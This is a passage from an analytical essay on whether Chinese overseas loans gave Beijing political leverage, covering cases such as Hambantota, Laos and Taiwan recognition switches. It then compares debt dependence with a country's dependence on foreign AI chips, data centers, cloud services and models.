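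The borrower has to keep a minimum balance in the account, for example one and a half times the next payment, and can withdraw anything above that only on agreed conditions. If it misses a payment, the bank can take what it is owed from the account without going to court, a right called set-off. The same oil income can also secure more loans, so the country may not regain full control of that income until it has repaid the last loan, perhaps 15 or 20 years after the first.

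Under a $1 billion loan from China Development Bank in 2010, Ecuador's state oil company had to sell PetroChina at least 15,000 barrels of crude oil a day, along with 380,000 barrels of fuel oil a month. PetroChina paid for the oil into an account at the bank, which could also use the money to settle anything else Ecuador owed it.

The arrangement mainly protects repayment. It lets the bank lend to governments that other lenders consider too risky, and it puts the bank ahead of other creditors, who cannot reach the money. A dollar account in Beijing protects repayment much better than a mortgage on a port, because the bank would have to take possession of the port and then sell or run it, probably amid public protests, to get any money from it.

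The borrower loses control of part of its income long before any default. In 14 mostly poor, commodity-exporting countries, Gelpern and colleagues found that balances in these accounts averaged 24 percent of a year's payments on foreign public debt, or 5 percent of government revenue. A government cannot use that money to pay teachers or defend its currency, and it probably earns less interest on the balance than it pays on its own borrowing. Parliament and the auditors may not know about the account, because the money never enters the country. More than 60 percent of the secured lending relied on income or assets unrelated to the project, so a lender could expect repayment even if the project was useless.

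The accounts could also make a political threat more powerful. If a country's oil brought $100 million a month into such an account and $30 million of that went to loan payments, a lender that froze the account would also hold up the other $70 million. In the earlier formula, *d* would be $70 million a month, and *T* would be the time the country needed to find another buyer and get out of the sales contract. The lender would need a default to justify the freeze, and the clauses on diplomatic relations and Chinese companies could provide one. But neither study describes a lender doing this for a political purpose.

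China Eximbank does not seem to have used even its ordinary rights against Kenya. In 2014 it made two loans, totaling about $3.5 billion, for a railway from Mombasa to Nairobi. A draft of the account agreement required the state railway company to hold $500 million in two accounts once both loans were in repayment. In June 2022 the accounts held only $193 million, a shortfall that would normally count as a default. There is also some evidence that Kenya missed payment dates, although its treasury denied defaulting. As far as Gelpern and colleagues could discover, China Eximbank did not demand early repayment or use its other remedies. It may have been patient partly because its position was weak, since the accounts were at a Kenyan bank in which the government held shares.

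Collateral can also prove worthless. In 2018 Ghana arranged for the Chinese state company Sinohydro to build up to $2 billion of roads and other public works. It promised to pay from future sales of refined bauxite, although it had no bauxite refinery. Seven years later it still had none, and the finance ministry had become responsible for repayment. Ghana stopped paying most of its foreign debts in December 2022 and agreed on restructuring terms with 25 official creditors in January 2025.

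### Hambantota

The port of Hambantota in southern Sri Lanka is the most famous alleged case of China seizing an asset for unpaid debt. Mahinda Rajapaksa, Sri Lanka's president from 2005 to 2015, championed the project. The Sri Lankan economist Umesh Moramudali counted five China Eximbank loans for the port between 2007 and 2014, totaling about $1.3 billion. The first, for $307 million, had an interest rate of 6.3 percent, and later ones were cheaper. The port opened in 2012 and lost money.

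By 2017 Sri Lanka's new government was short of dollars and looking for an investor. It agreed on terms with China Merchants Port, a state-controlled company listed in Hong Kong. *Potential Discloseable Transaction* (2017), the company's notice to its shareholders, sets out those terms. The company would invest up to $1.12 billion and gain the right to run the port for 99 years. For the first 15 years, Sri Lanka would also have to prevent anyone from developing a directly competing port within 100 kilometers. The two sides signed on July 29.

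Xinhua's *China, Sri Lanka ink Hambantota Port deal* (2017) and Moses, Springer and Gallagher's *Demystifying Chinese Overseas Lending and Development Finance* (2023) put the Chinese stake in Hambantota port at 70 percent, while China Merchants put it at 85 percent. The figures differ because the deal created two companies. China Merchants bought 85 percent of the one that runs the port, and that company bought 58 percent of the second, which is responsible for shared facilities such as the channel and breakwater. China Merchants therefore indirectly holds 49.3 percent of the second company (85 percent of 58 percent). Reports at the time valued the two companies at $794 million and $606 million respectively, which made its combined interest worth about $974 million out of $1.4 billion, or 70 percent.

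That $974 million is also what China Merchants agreed to pay Sri Lanka's ports authority. The remaining $146 million of the $1.12 billion went into the company's own account in Sri Lanka for port and shipping projects. The company could take this money back after a year if the two sides had not agreed how to spend it. Moses and colleagues therefore overstate what the government received when they describe all $1.12 billion as a boost to Sri Lanka's foreign reserves.

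According to *Update on Discloseable Transaction* (2017), the parties signed a supplementary agreement on December 8. The joint venture began operating the next day, according to PortNews' *China Merchants Port officially operates Hambantota Port* (2017). Sri Lanka's finance minister announced that the first $292 million had arrived. Ship Technology reported that nearly $100 million more would follow within a month and another $585 million over six months.

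A Chinese company bought most of the port from Sri Lanka's government, which added the money to its reserves because it needed dollars, largely to pay other creditors, including international bondholders. Sri Lanka still owed China Eximbank the loans for building the port. The deal was not a seizure, because the lender did not take the port in place of repayment.

Sri Lanka has limited ways to get the port back. The terms China Merchants published let it buy up to 20 percent of the port company, but only within the first ten years and generally at no less than the market price. After 70 years it can buy the whole Chinese holding at market value. If it doesn't, after 80 years it can pay one dollar to reduce that holding to 40 percent. When the 99 years are up, it gets the rest for another dollar. Xinhua described the 20 percent purchase differently, reporting that Sri Lanka would gradually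 buy another 20 percent after ten years, which would make the two sides equal partners.

Sri Lanka might well have refused these terms if it had had more money. Its shortage of money gave the buyer an advantage, but most of the pressure came from bonds due to other investors. When Sri Lanka defaulted in 2022, China did not take the rest of the port, and Moses and colleagues found that Sri Lanka had given China's navy no right of access. But that August Sri Lanka let a Chinese tracking ship, the Yuan Wang 5, dock there despite India's objections. It had first asked China to delay the visit, which suggests that the ship needed permission and that Sri Lanka found it awkward to refuse.

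### How often lenders took assets

In 2019 the Rhodium Group, a New York research firm, reviewed 40 cases in which borrowers had renegotiated Chinese debts. Forgiving some or all of the debt was the most common outcome, and seizures were very rare. Rhodium counted Hambantota as a seizure, so a stricter definition would make them even rarer. The count shows that lenders usually compromised, but not how much money they gave up, because it treats a small canceled loan the same as a postponed debt of a billion dollars.

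Moses and colleagues at Boston University examined eight well-known debt-trap accusations and found no evidence to support any of them. Ugandan newspapers had reported that the country could lose Entebbe airport, but the published contract did not list the airport as collateral. The lender's security was cash in a special account. In Montenegro and Nigeria, critics had misread a standard clause that lets a lender take a government to court or arbitration. Kenya had trouble repaying its railway loans but kept the port of Mombasa.

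The eight cases show that several famous stories were wrong. They are less useful for judging leverage, because Moses and colleagues mostly ask whether China lent to take assets or gain strategic power. Their description of the Entebbe case includes an arrangement that gave the lender access to Ugandan cash. Uganda's auditor general complained in 2019 that the account requirements were straining the country's finances.

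The political scientists Michal Himmer and Zdeněk Rod reached a similar conclusion in 2023. They looked for cases in which borrowers had given up property or something less tangible in exchange for debt relief, and found none in Kenya, Malaysia or the Maldives. They found only one debt-for-equity swap, in which a lender cancels debt in return for ownership. It was in Laos, and they could not establish how it came about.

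Laos is also the hardest case for the skeptics to explain. According to Himmer and Rod, China held about 40 percent of the country's debt. In September 2020, when its foreign reserves could not cover a year of debt payments, Laos agreed to put its high-voltage power grid into a new company in which China Southern Power Grid, a Chinese state company, would hold a majority stake. The following March, Laos gave the new company a 25-year concession to build and run the grid, including lines that export electricity to neighboring countries. During the same period, China allowed Laos to postpone large debt payments.

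The handover of Laos's power grid is much closer to the debt-trap story than Hambantota is. The government gave up control when it was close to default and China was its largest creditor, and the new owner was a Chinese state-owned company. Ships can use another port, but the whole of Laos depends on the grid, and electricity is one of the country's main exports.

The sale may also have an innocent explanation. The Lao state power company was deeply in debt and could not afford to improve the grid, so the government had reason to seek an outside investor even without pressure from Beijing. The parties have not published the full terms, and nobody has shown that Beijing made the sale a condition for postponing payments. If it did, this would be a clear case of leverage, even though no court or bank seized anything. Either way, China gained a position from which it could later pressure Laos.

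### Leverage without seizure

The best reply to the skeptics, which Laos illustrates, is that counting seized assets misses other forms of leverage. The count excludes the kind of bargain Chellaney described, in which a lender allows more time to repay in return for construction contracts, and it excludes Argentina, which gave up a policy without losing any property.

Postponement can even increase a lender's power, since the borrower will soon have to ask for more time. Ray (2025), a researcher at Boston University, describes how payments that China had suspended during the pandemic resumed when developing countries had little room to borrow elsewhere. Beijing can now offer them new terms or refuse. But a borrower close to default also has some power, because a creditor that pushes too hard may lose everything. This may help explain why China Eximbank was so patient with Kenya.

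The contracts support part of this reply. They give Chinese lenders strong means of getting paid and protecting Chinese projects, and the Argentine case shows that one lender was willing to use them. The contracts are much weaker evidence of influence over foreign policy. The diplomatic clause covers only a complete break in relations, which few governments would consider anyway, and no contract in the sample requires a borrower to vote with China at the United Nations. A lender could still make such a demand informally and back it up with its control of the money.

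Any leverage from the contracts also weakens as the borrower repays, and it ends with the last secured loan. For an oil exporter that keeps borrowing against the same account, this can take decades. China Development Bank, the lender that most often secures its loans, has sharply cut its lending to developing countries, so fewer governments are taking on such commitments to it. But 45 percent of the newer contracts that Gelpern and colleagues have collected, signed between 2022 and 2025, are secured.

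## Whether Chinese loans changed how borrowing governments acted

Argentina's retreat over the Patagonian dams shows that a Chinese bank could make a government keep a Chinese construction project. Foreign policy is a harder test of influence, and most researchers have studied it through votes in the United Nations General Assembly. Each member has one vote, the votes are public, and China and the United States regularly take opposite sides. If lending brings influence, borrowers should vote more like China after they borrow, but researchers disagree about whether they do. The clearest return Beijing got for its money was diplomatic recognition by governments that had recognized Taiwan.

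### How votes become a measure of alignment

The simplest measure is how often two countries vote the same way in the UN General Assembly, but it depends on which resolutions the Assembly votes on. Suppose a country agrees with China on 70 of 100 resolutions. The next year, the Assembly votes on the same 100 plus 20 new ones on nuclear weapons, and the country disagrees with China on all 20. Agreement falls from 70 percent to 58 percent, although neither government has changed its position.

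How closely countries vote with China depends partly on which resolutions come up. In *Chinese official lending, infrastructure development and bilateral political alignment*, Durif, Monnier and Di Meglio (2024) scored how closely 47 African countries voted with China on 1,630 resolutions between 2000 and 2020, with 1 meaning identical votes. The average was 0.76 on the Middle East, human rights, colonialism and economic questions, but 0.64 on disarmament and nuclear weapons, perhaps because China has nuclear weapons and exports arms. Africa's overall score rose to 0.76 and then fell to 0.63 by 2016. Durif and colleagues attribute the largest part of that fall to a change in the mix of resolutions.

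Many researchers therefore use ideal points. A statistical model places every country on a line and estimates where each resolution divides it, choosing the positions that best reproduce the recorded votes. Countries on one side of the division tend to vote yes and those on the other side no. In the session that ended in 2020, the United States was at 2.71 and China at −1.65, a distance of 4.36 units. An ideal point describes how a government voted, which may differ from what it wanted. It also does not show which resolutions a government changed its mind about, or whether Beijing cared about them.

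### Why it is hard to tell what the loans caused

Durif and colleagues cite a vote on a resolution about the withdrawal of Russian forces from Ukraine. Of the 52 countries that voted against it, abstained or stayed away, 44 belonged to the Belt and Road Initiative. This is weak evidence of Chinese influence, because about 150 countries have joined the initiative and roughly 100 of them voted for the resolution.

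A more serious difficulty is that China may give more aid to countries that already agree with it. According to an estimate in AidData's *Reflections on this week's coverage in The Economist*, a country that votes with China 10 percentage points more often receives 86 percent more Chinese aid on average. If so, recipients will vote with China more than other countries do even if the aid changes nobody's vote.

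That estimate covers aid on generous terms. Several researchers have concluded that China's commercial lending follows economic interests instead, but Moura (2024) disagrees in *Profit or Power*. Using data on 148 developing countries from 2000 to 2017, Moura found that after Xi Jinping came to power, China lent more, and on better terms, to countries whose foreign policies were already far from Washington's. Under Xi, it lent $64 billion to Russia and $37 billion to Venezuela, both of which already opposed the United States.

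Moura thinks the purpose is to keep such countries and Washington apart. If so, a successful loan might change no votes, because it would stop a government from drifting toward the United States. A study that measures changes in votes would miss that influence. But the idea is also very hard to disprove, because nobody can observe how the government would have voted without the loan.

Researchers deal with the problem in two main ways. One is to compare each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as long-standing close ties with Beijing. The other is to find an instrument, something that changes how much a country borrows but has no other connection to how it votes. If votes shift when the instrument changes borrowing, the loans are the likely cause.

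### Whether borrowers voted more like China

Räss, Ren and Wagner (2022), in *Hidden Strings Attached?*, found that China's commercially oriented aid brought recipients closer to its foreign policy. Such aid is the dominant form of Chinese aid and includes much of the country's lending on near-market terms. Democracies moved strongly toward China after receiving the money, but autocracies did not.

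The result is surprising because loans might be expected to sway a ruler who answers to nobody more easily. Many autocracies may already have voted so much like China that they had little room to move closer. Elected leaders may also value a new road or power plant more when they face an election. Either way, closer voting after a loan may reflect goodwill rather than leverage.

Durif and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion for Africa. They estimated that an extra $500 million of Chinese loans in one year lowers a country's voting score by about 0.03. They think heavy, expensive debt has worsened relations with Beijing, while trade and direct investment have improved them.

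The paper's evidence that loans damage relations is weak, mainly because of its instrument, a country's debt to China divided by the country's GDP. The method works only if this ratio affects votes solely through new loans, as the paper claims. But the paper also hypothesizes that a rising debt ratio damages relations by bringing a country closer to financial trouble. If so, the ratio affects votes directly and is not a valid instrument. A recession would also raise the ratio without any new borrowing, and could change a government's foreign policy for reasons unrelated to China.

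Another reason for doubt is that the effect is statistically significant only after each year's score is averaged with those of the years before and after. The model also compares countries with their own past without removing changes that affect all of Africa in the same year. Chinese lending was climbing toward its 2016 peak while the mix of UN resolutions was lowering scores across the continent, so some of the apparent damage from loans could come from the Assembly's agenda. And among the ten largest borrowers, a higher debt ratio went with closer alignment to China.

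*The Other China Shock* (Ahuja, Mosley and Rosendorff, 2026) uses a better instrument. It starts with China's foreign currency reserves and steel production, which affect how much Chinese banks want to lend abroad. It multiplies these by each country's past share of Chinese projects, because a lending boom mostly reaches countries where Chinese lenders are already active. A rise in Chinese steel output is unlikely to change how Zambia votes except through loans and projects, although trade with China could be another route. The paper uses the instrument to study bond markets, so it does not settle whether Chinese loans change votes.

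### Two rival creditors and a borrower in trouble

Most governments that borrow from China also owe money to Western governments, the World Bank or the IMF. Economists call this a common-agency problem, in which one agent (the borrowing government) has several principals who want different things from it. If China and the West have about equally strong claims on a government, their influence partly cancels out and the government can vote as it likes. An observer could then infer little about its votes, even from large loans by both sides.

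In *Shifting political influence?*, Steinwand (2024) expects countries that owe money mostly to China to turn toward the West when they cannot pay. China rarely writes off part of a loan, and its rescue loans are expensive. The IMF and the Paris Club have established procedures for providing new money and sharing losses, but they hesitate to help if their money might go to repay China. The borrower therefore has to persuade them to help, and one easy way to do so is to vote with Western governments more often.

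Steinwand tested this on 26 low-income countries between 1990 and 2020, which gave him 672 yearly observations. He measured trouble by the value of a country's arrears, the payments it had missed to creditors of all kinds. To measure dependence on China, he took *α*, China's share of the debt a country owed to China and the West combined. Where that share was above one half, he converted it into a tilt toward China:

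*tilt = 1 − 2√(α(1 − α))*

The tilt is 0 when a country owes both sides the same amount and 1 when it owes everything to China. It rises slowly at first, so a country that owes China 73 percent of this debt has a tilt of only 0.11.

In his main model, which allows for fixed differences between countries and for events that affect all of them in one year, the predicted shift in a country's ideal point is

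*(0.036 + 3.801 × tilt) × arrears*

with arrears in hundreds of millions of dollars. Positive numbers mean movement toward the West. Steinwand's typical case is a country with a tilt of 0.11, the median among countries that owed more to China than to the West, whose arrears rise by $69.3 million. The formula gives a shift of about 0.31 units, or 7.1 percent of the distance between China and the United States in 2020. For countries that owed mostly to the West, arrears had almost no effect, as Steinwand predicted.

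A shift of that size would be noticeable but would leave the country much closer to China than to the United States. The formula becomes implausible at the extremes, because a country with the same arrears that owed everything to China would move about 2.7 units, more than the distance between the most and least Western-leaning observations in the sample. The average tilt was just 0.041, so few countries owed much more to China than to the West, and those few largely determine the result.

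Steinwand also used an instrument for arrears based on American interest rates and the strength of the dollar. Higher rates and a stronger dollar make debts harder to repay, especially for countries that borrowed in dollars, and neither has an obvious direct effect on UN votes. The results are in the same direction but weaker. The key estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level when adjusted for both country and year, and it cannot be distinguished from zero when adjusted for country alone. The instrument also predicts arrears poorly, which makes the size of these estimates unreliable.

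Even if the shift is real, it may have another cause. A debt crisis can bring down a government, and the new government may vote differently because it has different views. The sample also leaves out most of the countries at the center of the debt-trap argument, including Sri Lanka, Laos and Kenya, because they were not poor enough to be included.

Still, Steinwand's finding fits poorly with the debt-trap thesis. Chellaney expected borrowers to become more obedient to China when they could not pay. In these 26 countries, borrowers in trouble seem to have moved away from China and toward whoever might lend to them next. This is compatible with what Räss and colleagues found, because governments may vote with China while they hope for more money and stop once they need a rescue that China won't provide.

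### Money for the chairs of regional organizations

The yearly change of chair in two regional organizations allows a cleaner test of China's motives. The chair of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) rotates among countries in alphabetical order, and the chair of the African Union rotates among the continent's five regions. China has little say in whose turn it is, so if a country gets more Chinese money in its year as chair, friendship is an unlikely explanation. China has reason to court the chair, who shapes the agenda and often speaks for all the members.

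*Strategies of a Rising Power*, Chen's 2025 article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, compares Chinese finance to governments in the years they held the chair with finance in their other years, from 2000 to 2017. Governments in the chair received seven times more from Chinese government agencies, such as the commerce ministry, an increase of about $90 million for an average commitment of $12 million. The result is strong when Chen combines the two regions but only weakly significant in each region alone.

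She found no such increase in lending by China's policy banks or commercial banks. Those estimates are too imprecise to rule out some effect, but a direct comparison suggested that any effect was smaller than for the agencies. She also found no sign that China gave more to countries holding a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, although earlier research had found that Western donors did.

In Africa, Chinese government agencies committed about $12 billion over these years, while the policy banks committed $157 billion and the commercial banks $26 billion. The agencies' funding, which responded to political opportunity, was therefore about 6 percent of the total, and much of it came as grants and interest-free loans. The big infrastructure loans that dominate the debt-trap debate seem to have been made for other reasons. This fits Jones and Hameiri's account, in which the policy banks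 mostly want to be repaid.

Chen measured where the money went, but not what the chairs did in return. Her best example of a return is Cambodia, which chaired ASEAN in 2012. Vietnam and the Philippines wanted the group's joint statement to criticize Chinese behavior in the South China Sea. Cambodia blocked it, and ASEAN failed to issue a joint statement for the first time in 45 years. Two months later China pledged more than $500 million in loans and grants and thanked Cambodia for its part in maintaining good cooperation.

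Chellaney cites Cambodia as a country that debt had made compliant. In Chen's account, China seems instead to have won Cambodia over slowly and then rewarded it. Cambodia's leader, Hun Sen, had once called China the "root of everything that is evil", and Beijing spent about a decade winning him over after his coup in 1997. Chen also argues that a lender loses its leverage once it pays out a loan, so China does better to promise money during a country's year as ASEAN chair and release it after the country has done what it promised.

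### Recognition of Taiwan

Because Beijing refuses relations with governments that recognize Taiwan, every government has to choose between the two. The choice is public and Beijing's preference is clear, so recognition is much better evidence of influence than a small shift in UN voting. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, counts eleven governments that switched from Taiwan to China in less than a decade, while others count ten.

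Money often changed hands around the time of a switch. Global Taiwan Institute's *Why Countries Abandon Taiwan* (2024) lists several cases:

| Country | Chinese money around the switch |
|---|---|
| Kiribati | $66 million grant in 2019, shortly before it cut ties with Taiwan |
| El Salvador | $150 million a few months after switching |
| Nicaragua | Promise of an airport and a gas terminal worth $430 million |
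| Solomon Islands | Promise of $500 million |

ThePrint's *'No cost too high for China'* puts Chinese aid to nine countries that switched recognition from Taiwan to Beijing between 2016 and 2023 at about $1.89 billion, an average of $210 million each. That is less than a thousandth of AidData's total for Chinese lending and grants worldwide since 2000. Beijing probably got more political return from this money than from anything else it spent abroad, partly because these countries were small and gave up little by switching.

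Money may not have decided every government's choice to recognize Beijing. China is a huge market and a permanent member of the Security Council, and most of the world recognized it long ago without a special payment. *The Impact of Diplomatic Ties on Economic Development*, a study of Latin America and the Caribbean, quotes an interviewee who called ties with China the "default mode" in Latin America because governments expect much more aid and investment from China than from Taiwan. But that expectation results from Beijing's policy. In Radio Free Asia's *Is China engaged in dollar diplomacy?*, Brad Parks of AidData said that countries recognizing Taiwan are automatically ineligible for Chinese aid. Countries that don't recognize Taiwan receive an average of 1.6 more Chinese projects a year.

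Senegal, Liberia, Gambia and Chad each switched diplomatic recognition between Taiwan and China during the period Chen studied. Their governments received far less from Chinese government agencies while they recognized Taiwan. Chen notes exceptions, such as a bridge in Senegal that China financed while Senegal still recognized Taiwan. Money from Chinese banks did not change in the same way.

These switches show entry leverage rather than coercion. A government that recognizes Taiwan receives little or nothing from China's aid agencies, so Beijing has little or no aid to take away. Instead, it offers something new if the government switches recognition to Beijing. If Kiribati had refused the $66 million, it would have been no worse off than if China had never offered it. The debt-trap thesis requires a government to be in debt to Beijing already, and Kiribati was not. China could also threaten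 these countries' trade, but the known cases mostly involve promises.

Once a government has switched recognition from Taiwan to Beijing, it has Chinese projects under way and hopes for more. Some loan contracts also let the lender demand repayment if relations break down. Switching back would put the projects at risk and could trigger repayment. This gives Beijing some leverage, through the threat of a cut-off, over a government that originally switched for the money.

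Some governments that switched to China have a reason to switch back, because they expected a vast new market for their products and appear to have gained mainly a new supplier. *Diplomatic Relations and Trade*, a study of 90 developing countries from 1995 to 2019, found that after a country switched, its exports to China fell 56 percent and its imports from China rose 25 percent.

Honduras broke off relations with Taiwan in March 2023, but the break may not last. In June 2026 Taiwan announced that the two were discussing restoring diplomatic relations (Lagos, *Taiwán revela conversaciones con Honduras para restablecer relaciones diplomáticas*, 2026). Honduras denied it within days, and China's embassy supported the denial (La Prensa, *Embajada de China respalda a Honduras por descartar vínculos con Taiwán*, 2026). A week later, the Honduran foreign ministry said it was still reviewing its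 relations with both China and Taiwan and would decide based on the national interest (La Prensa, *Honduras evaluará relaciones con China y Taiwán según interés nacional*, 2026). In September Taiwan's foreign minister met a Honduran congressman in Taipei and said he was open to all possibilities (Focus Taiwan, *Honduran lawmaker visits Taiwan, meets with FM amid severed ties*, 2026).

Nicaragua restored relations with Taiwan in 1990 and Saint Lucia did so in 2007, though Nicaragua broke them again in 2021. The headline of Proceso Digital's *Desafío* (2026), which says that no country has ever restored relations with Taiwan after breaking them, is therefore true only of the recent wave of breaks. Taiwan could outbid China more easily in 1990 and 2007, so the lack of recent restorations may owe more to China's growing wealth than to anything in its loans.

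### How long the influence lasted, and what votes miss

China's influence over the country chairing a regional body lasts at most a year unless the relationship goes deeper, because the chair then passes to another country and Beijing has to start again. Diplomatic recognition has lasted much longer. A government that has moved its embassy to Beijing can leave it there without doing anything more, but it has to decide again whether to side with China at each UN vote or turn as chair.

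The voting studies provide less evidence about how long influence lasts. In Steinwand's model, a country keeps about 68 percent of its position from one year to the next. If a debt crisis moved its votes toward the West and then ended, roughly a third of the shift would remain after three years. A shift toward China won with a single loan would fade at the same rate. China may therefore have to keep paying for the influence that Räss and colleagues found.

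UN votes also poorly reflect what lenders want most. The Assembly's resolutions are generally not binding, so a government can please a creditor there while giving up almost nothing. Decisions on naval visits, mining licenses or telephone networks matter more, but they don't appear in UN voting records. The ASEAN statement that Cambodia blocked in 2012 never came to a vote at the UN. Chen writes that when African leaders restricted the donkey trade in 2024, they took care not to present the ban as anti-Chinese, although Chinese demand drove the trade. They may have feared losing Chinese money or just been polite to a partner they intended to keep.

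## How dependence on chips, data centers, cloud services and models differs from debt

Once a lender has paid out a loan, the borrower can hurt it by not repaying. A company that rents out computing power or sells access to a model is in nearly the opposite position, because it provides its service continuously and can cut the customer off at a point when the customer rarely owes it more than a few months' fees.

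Borrowers have some protections that cloud customers lack. A lender that pushes a borrower into default may lose its capital, while a cloud company that cuts off a large customer loses revenue but no loaned capital. A debt also shrinks with each payment, whereas a ministry tends to rely more on its cloud provider every year as it moves more records and tasks to the provider's systems.

China Development Bank can demand early repayment only after an event of default listed in the loan contract. A cloud or model supplier needs only an order from its own government to cut off service. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that customers usually have no contractual remedy, because the supplier is obeying the law. But the supplier's government must have the legal power to give the order, since America's cloud and model companies are private, unlike China's state-owned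 policy banks.

Satellite navigation is a closer precedent for dependence on AI than lending is. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of denial was enough to make others build alternatives. Russia and China would probably have wanted their own systems for military reasons anyway. Galileo is stronger evidence, because most of the countries that paid for it were American allies.

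Some layers of the AI stack resemble a finished road, which the supplier can't take back, and others resemble the GPS signal, which the supplier can still withhold. The times in this table are rough judgments, because nobody has measured most of them.

| Layer | What the supplier can withhold | When it hurts | Time to replace | Who holds the legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | Updates, repairs, technical help | After months or years | Years for a whole fleet | Mainly the host; the exporting state over support and resale |
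| Chips not yet delivered | The delivery | At the next expansion or renewal | Months to years, if another maker has stock | The exporting state |
| Data-center building | Almost nothing once it is finished | Rarely | Years | The host |
| Data-center operation | Staff, passwords, remote administration | Within days or weeks | Weeks to months | The host and the operator's home state |
| Cloud service | The service and access to stored data | At once | Months to years without a tested copy | Mainly the provider's home state |
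| Closed model | Access | At once | Days for a simple use, months for a complex one | The developer's home state |
| Open-weight model | The next version | When the downloaded copy falls behind | Depends on what rivals release | The developer's home state, over future releases only |

### Chips before and after delivery

An installed chip works without its maker's permission. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's chips do not and should not have remote kill switches. The company has a commercial reason to say so, but the same reason makes the statement more believable, since the discovery of a hidden switch would ruin its sales abroad. NVIDIA could still withhold software updates, security fixes, spare parts and engineers. The chips would keep running, but their owners could not replace failed parts, and new programs might not run on the old software.

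American law may give Washington more control over chips after they are installed. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to build security mechanisms into advanced AI chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says these could include software-based authentication and regular location checks through a server. The chip industry's association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has also developed a service that lets data-center operators monitor their own chips, which The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* links to pressure from Washington.

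The bill is meant to stop smuggling to China. Knowing where a chip is would help the US government decide which buyers to refuse next time, but it wouldn't let the government switch the chip off. If a future rule made chips stop working unless they could check in with an American server, owning one would be much more like renting it.

The exporting state has far more power before delivery, because it can still refuse a license. A refusal stops the buyer from expanding but leaves its existing machines in place. This hurts a country that has just promised its companies a large new data center much more than one whose needs are steady.

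A license to buy chips is also worth less to a buyer that lacks other things needed to run them. Yu (2026) stresses in *The AI Race Beyond Chips* that a license only gives permission to buy. The buyer still has to build the electrical substation, wait for a grid connection and find water for cooling. A government that lacks the power supply to run more chips has little reason to make a large concession for the right to import them.

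The value of a promise of future chips also depends on whether the supplier country can keep it. In November 2026 lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills on chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more power over sales of advanced chips. The immediate concern is China, but any buyer that makes concessions to one administration has to consider what Congress or the next president might do.

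### Why short chip lifetimes cut both ways

Estimates of how long an AI chip remains useful vary widely. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) puts the usual replacement cycle in data centers at about three years. By March 2026, second-hand prices for Nvidia's A100 had fallen 84 percent from launch, and those for the older V100 had fallen more than 99 percent, to $60. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that France's national supercomputer, Jean Zay, keeps its chips in intensive use for five or six years and then in lighter use for several more.

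The estimates differ partly because a chip can lose its commercial value long before it stops working. *DumpsterCluster* describes running a 70-billion-parameter model on discarded processors. A profit-seeking cloud company has to replace old chips when rivals' newer ones do the same work with less electricity, but a government that has lost its supplier can keep using them and pay the higher power bill.

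A country that builds a data center must keep buying chips to keep it up to date. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), a permanent rise in demand for computing will require sustained, rapid replacement investment. Every few years, the supplier therefore regains the leverage it had at the first sale. A lender regains its initial leverage only when the borrower wants another loan, and a country that borrowed to build a railway may never want one once the railway is finished.

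Each replacement is also a chance to change supplier. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips and replaces 2,000 a year. It could buy one year's batch from a second maker and test it on real work. If those chips were good enough, the second maker could supply 40 percent of the data center's chips after two years, without any being scrapped early. If the data center hadn't switched and its original supplier stopped selling to it for a year, it would still have 10,000 chips, 2,000 of them past their planned life.

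For now, suppliers benefit more from this replacement cycle than buyers do. Nvidia dominates the market, and many customers have written their software for CUDA, its programming platform, and may have to rewrite and retest it to use another maker's chips. A regular chance to switch suppliers does little for buyers if nobody else can deliver enough chips, but it would quickly become useful if a second large maker appeared. Lasting leverage over chips therefore depends more on what rival makers can produce than on what buyers have already installed.

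### Hosting a data center and controlling it

A data center's building, power lines and cooling plant can last for decades and cannot be moved abroad. The host government can inspect the site, tax it, cut its electricity or take it over. Vernon's obsolescing bargain applies almost unchanged to this layer, and the foreign investor has more reason to worry than the host does.

But the land and building do not determine who can use the machines inside. According to Yu, that depends on who controls access to the capacity, who sets its price, who governs the data, whose operating standards apply, and what happens to these rights when the parties fall out. Financing and operating contracts, which the parties rarely publish, settle these points. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty,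 the ability to see what the systems are doing and keep them running. For example, a government could seize a data center with thousands of working processors but be unable to operate them because it lacked the passwords.

A data center can also bring ordinary financial dependence. Yu describes a $1 billion project in Kenya, involving Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, that stalled over payment guarantees for its capacity and over how much electricity it needed. Such a guarantee could leave a government paying for computing capacity that nobody used. If the processors also became obsolete before the loans were repaid, the government could still owe money on them and depend on a foreign company to run them.

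Countries can hold different positions in the AI supply chain, even apart from their contracts. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data-center capacity. It records separately which elements a country's companies supply and which are produced on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland supply nine elements, but only one is produced there. Vietnam's companies supply one element, but the country hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips.

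Liu and Turobov warn that neither link is enough to establish government control. The Swiss government may have no law that lets it direct what a Swiss company makes abroad, and Vietnam can close a foreign-owned factory but can't make the owner send it designs. The counts also don't measure leverage, because an element that only one company in the world can supply counts the same as one that dozens of countries produce.

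### What a review of 775 data centers found

The nationality of a data center's operator matters because states claim authority over their own companies (the nationality principle) as well as their own territory (the territorial principle). If an American company runs a data center in Kenya, Kenya has a claim because the building is there, and the United States has one because the operator is American.

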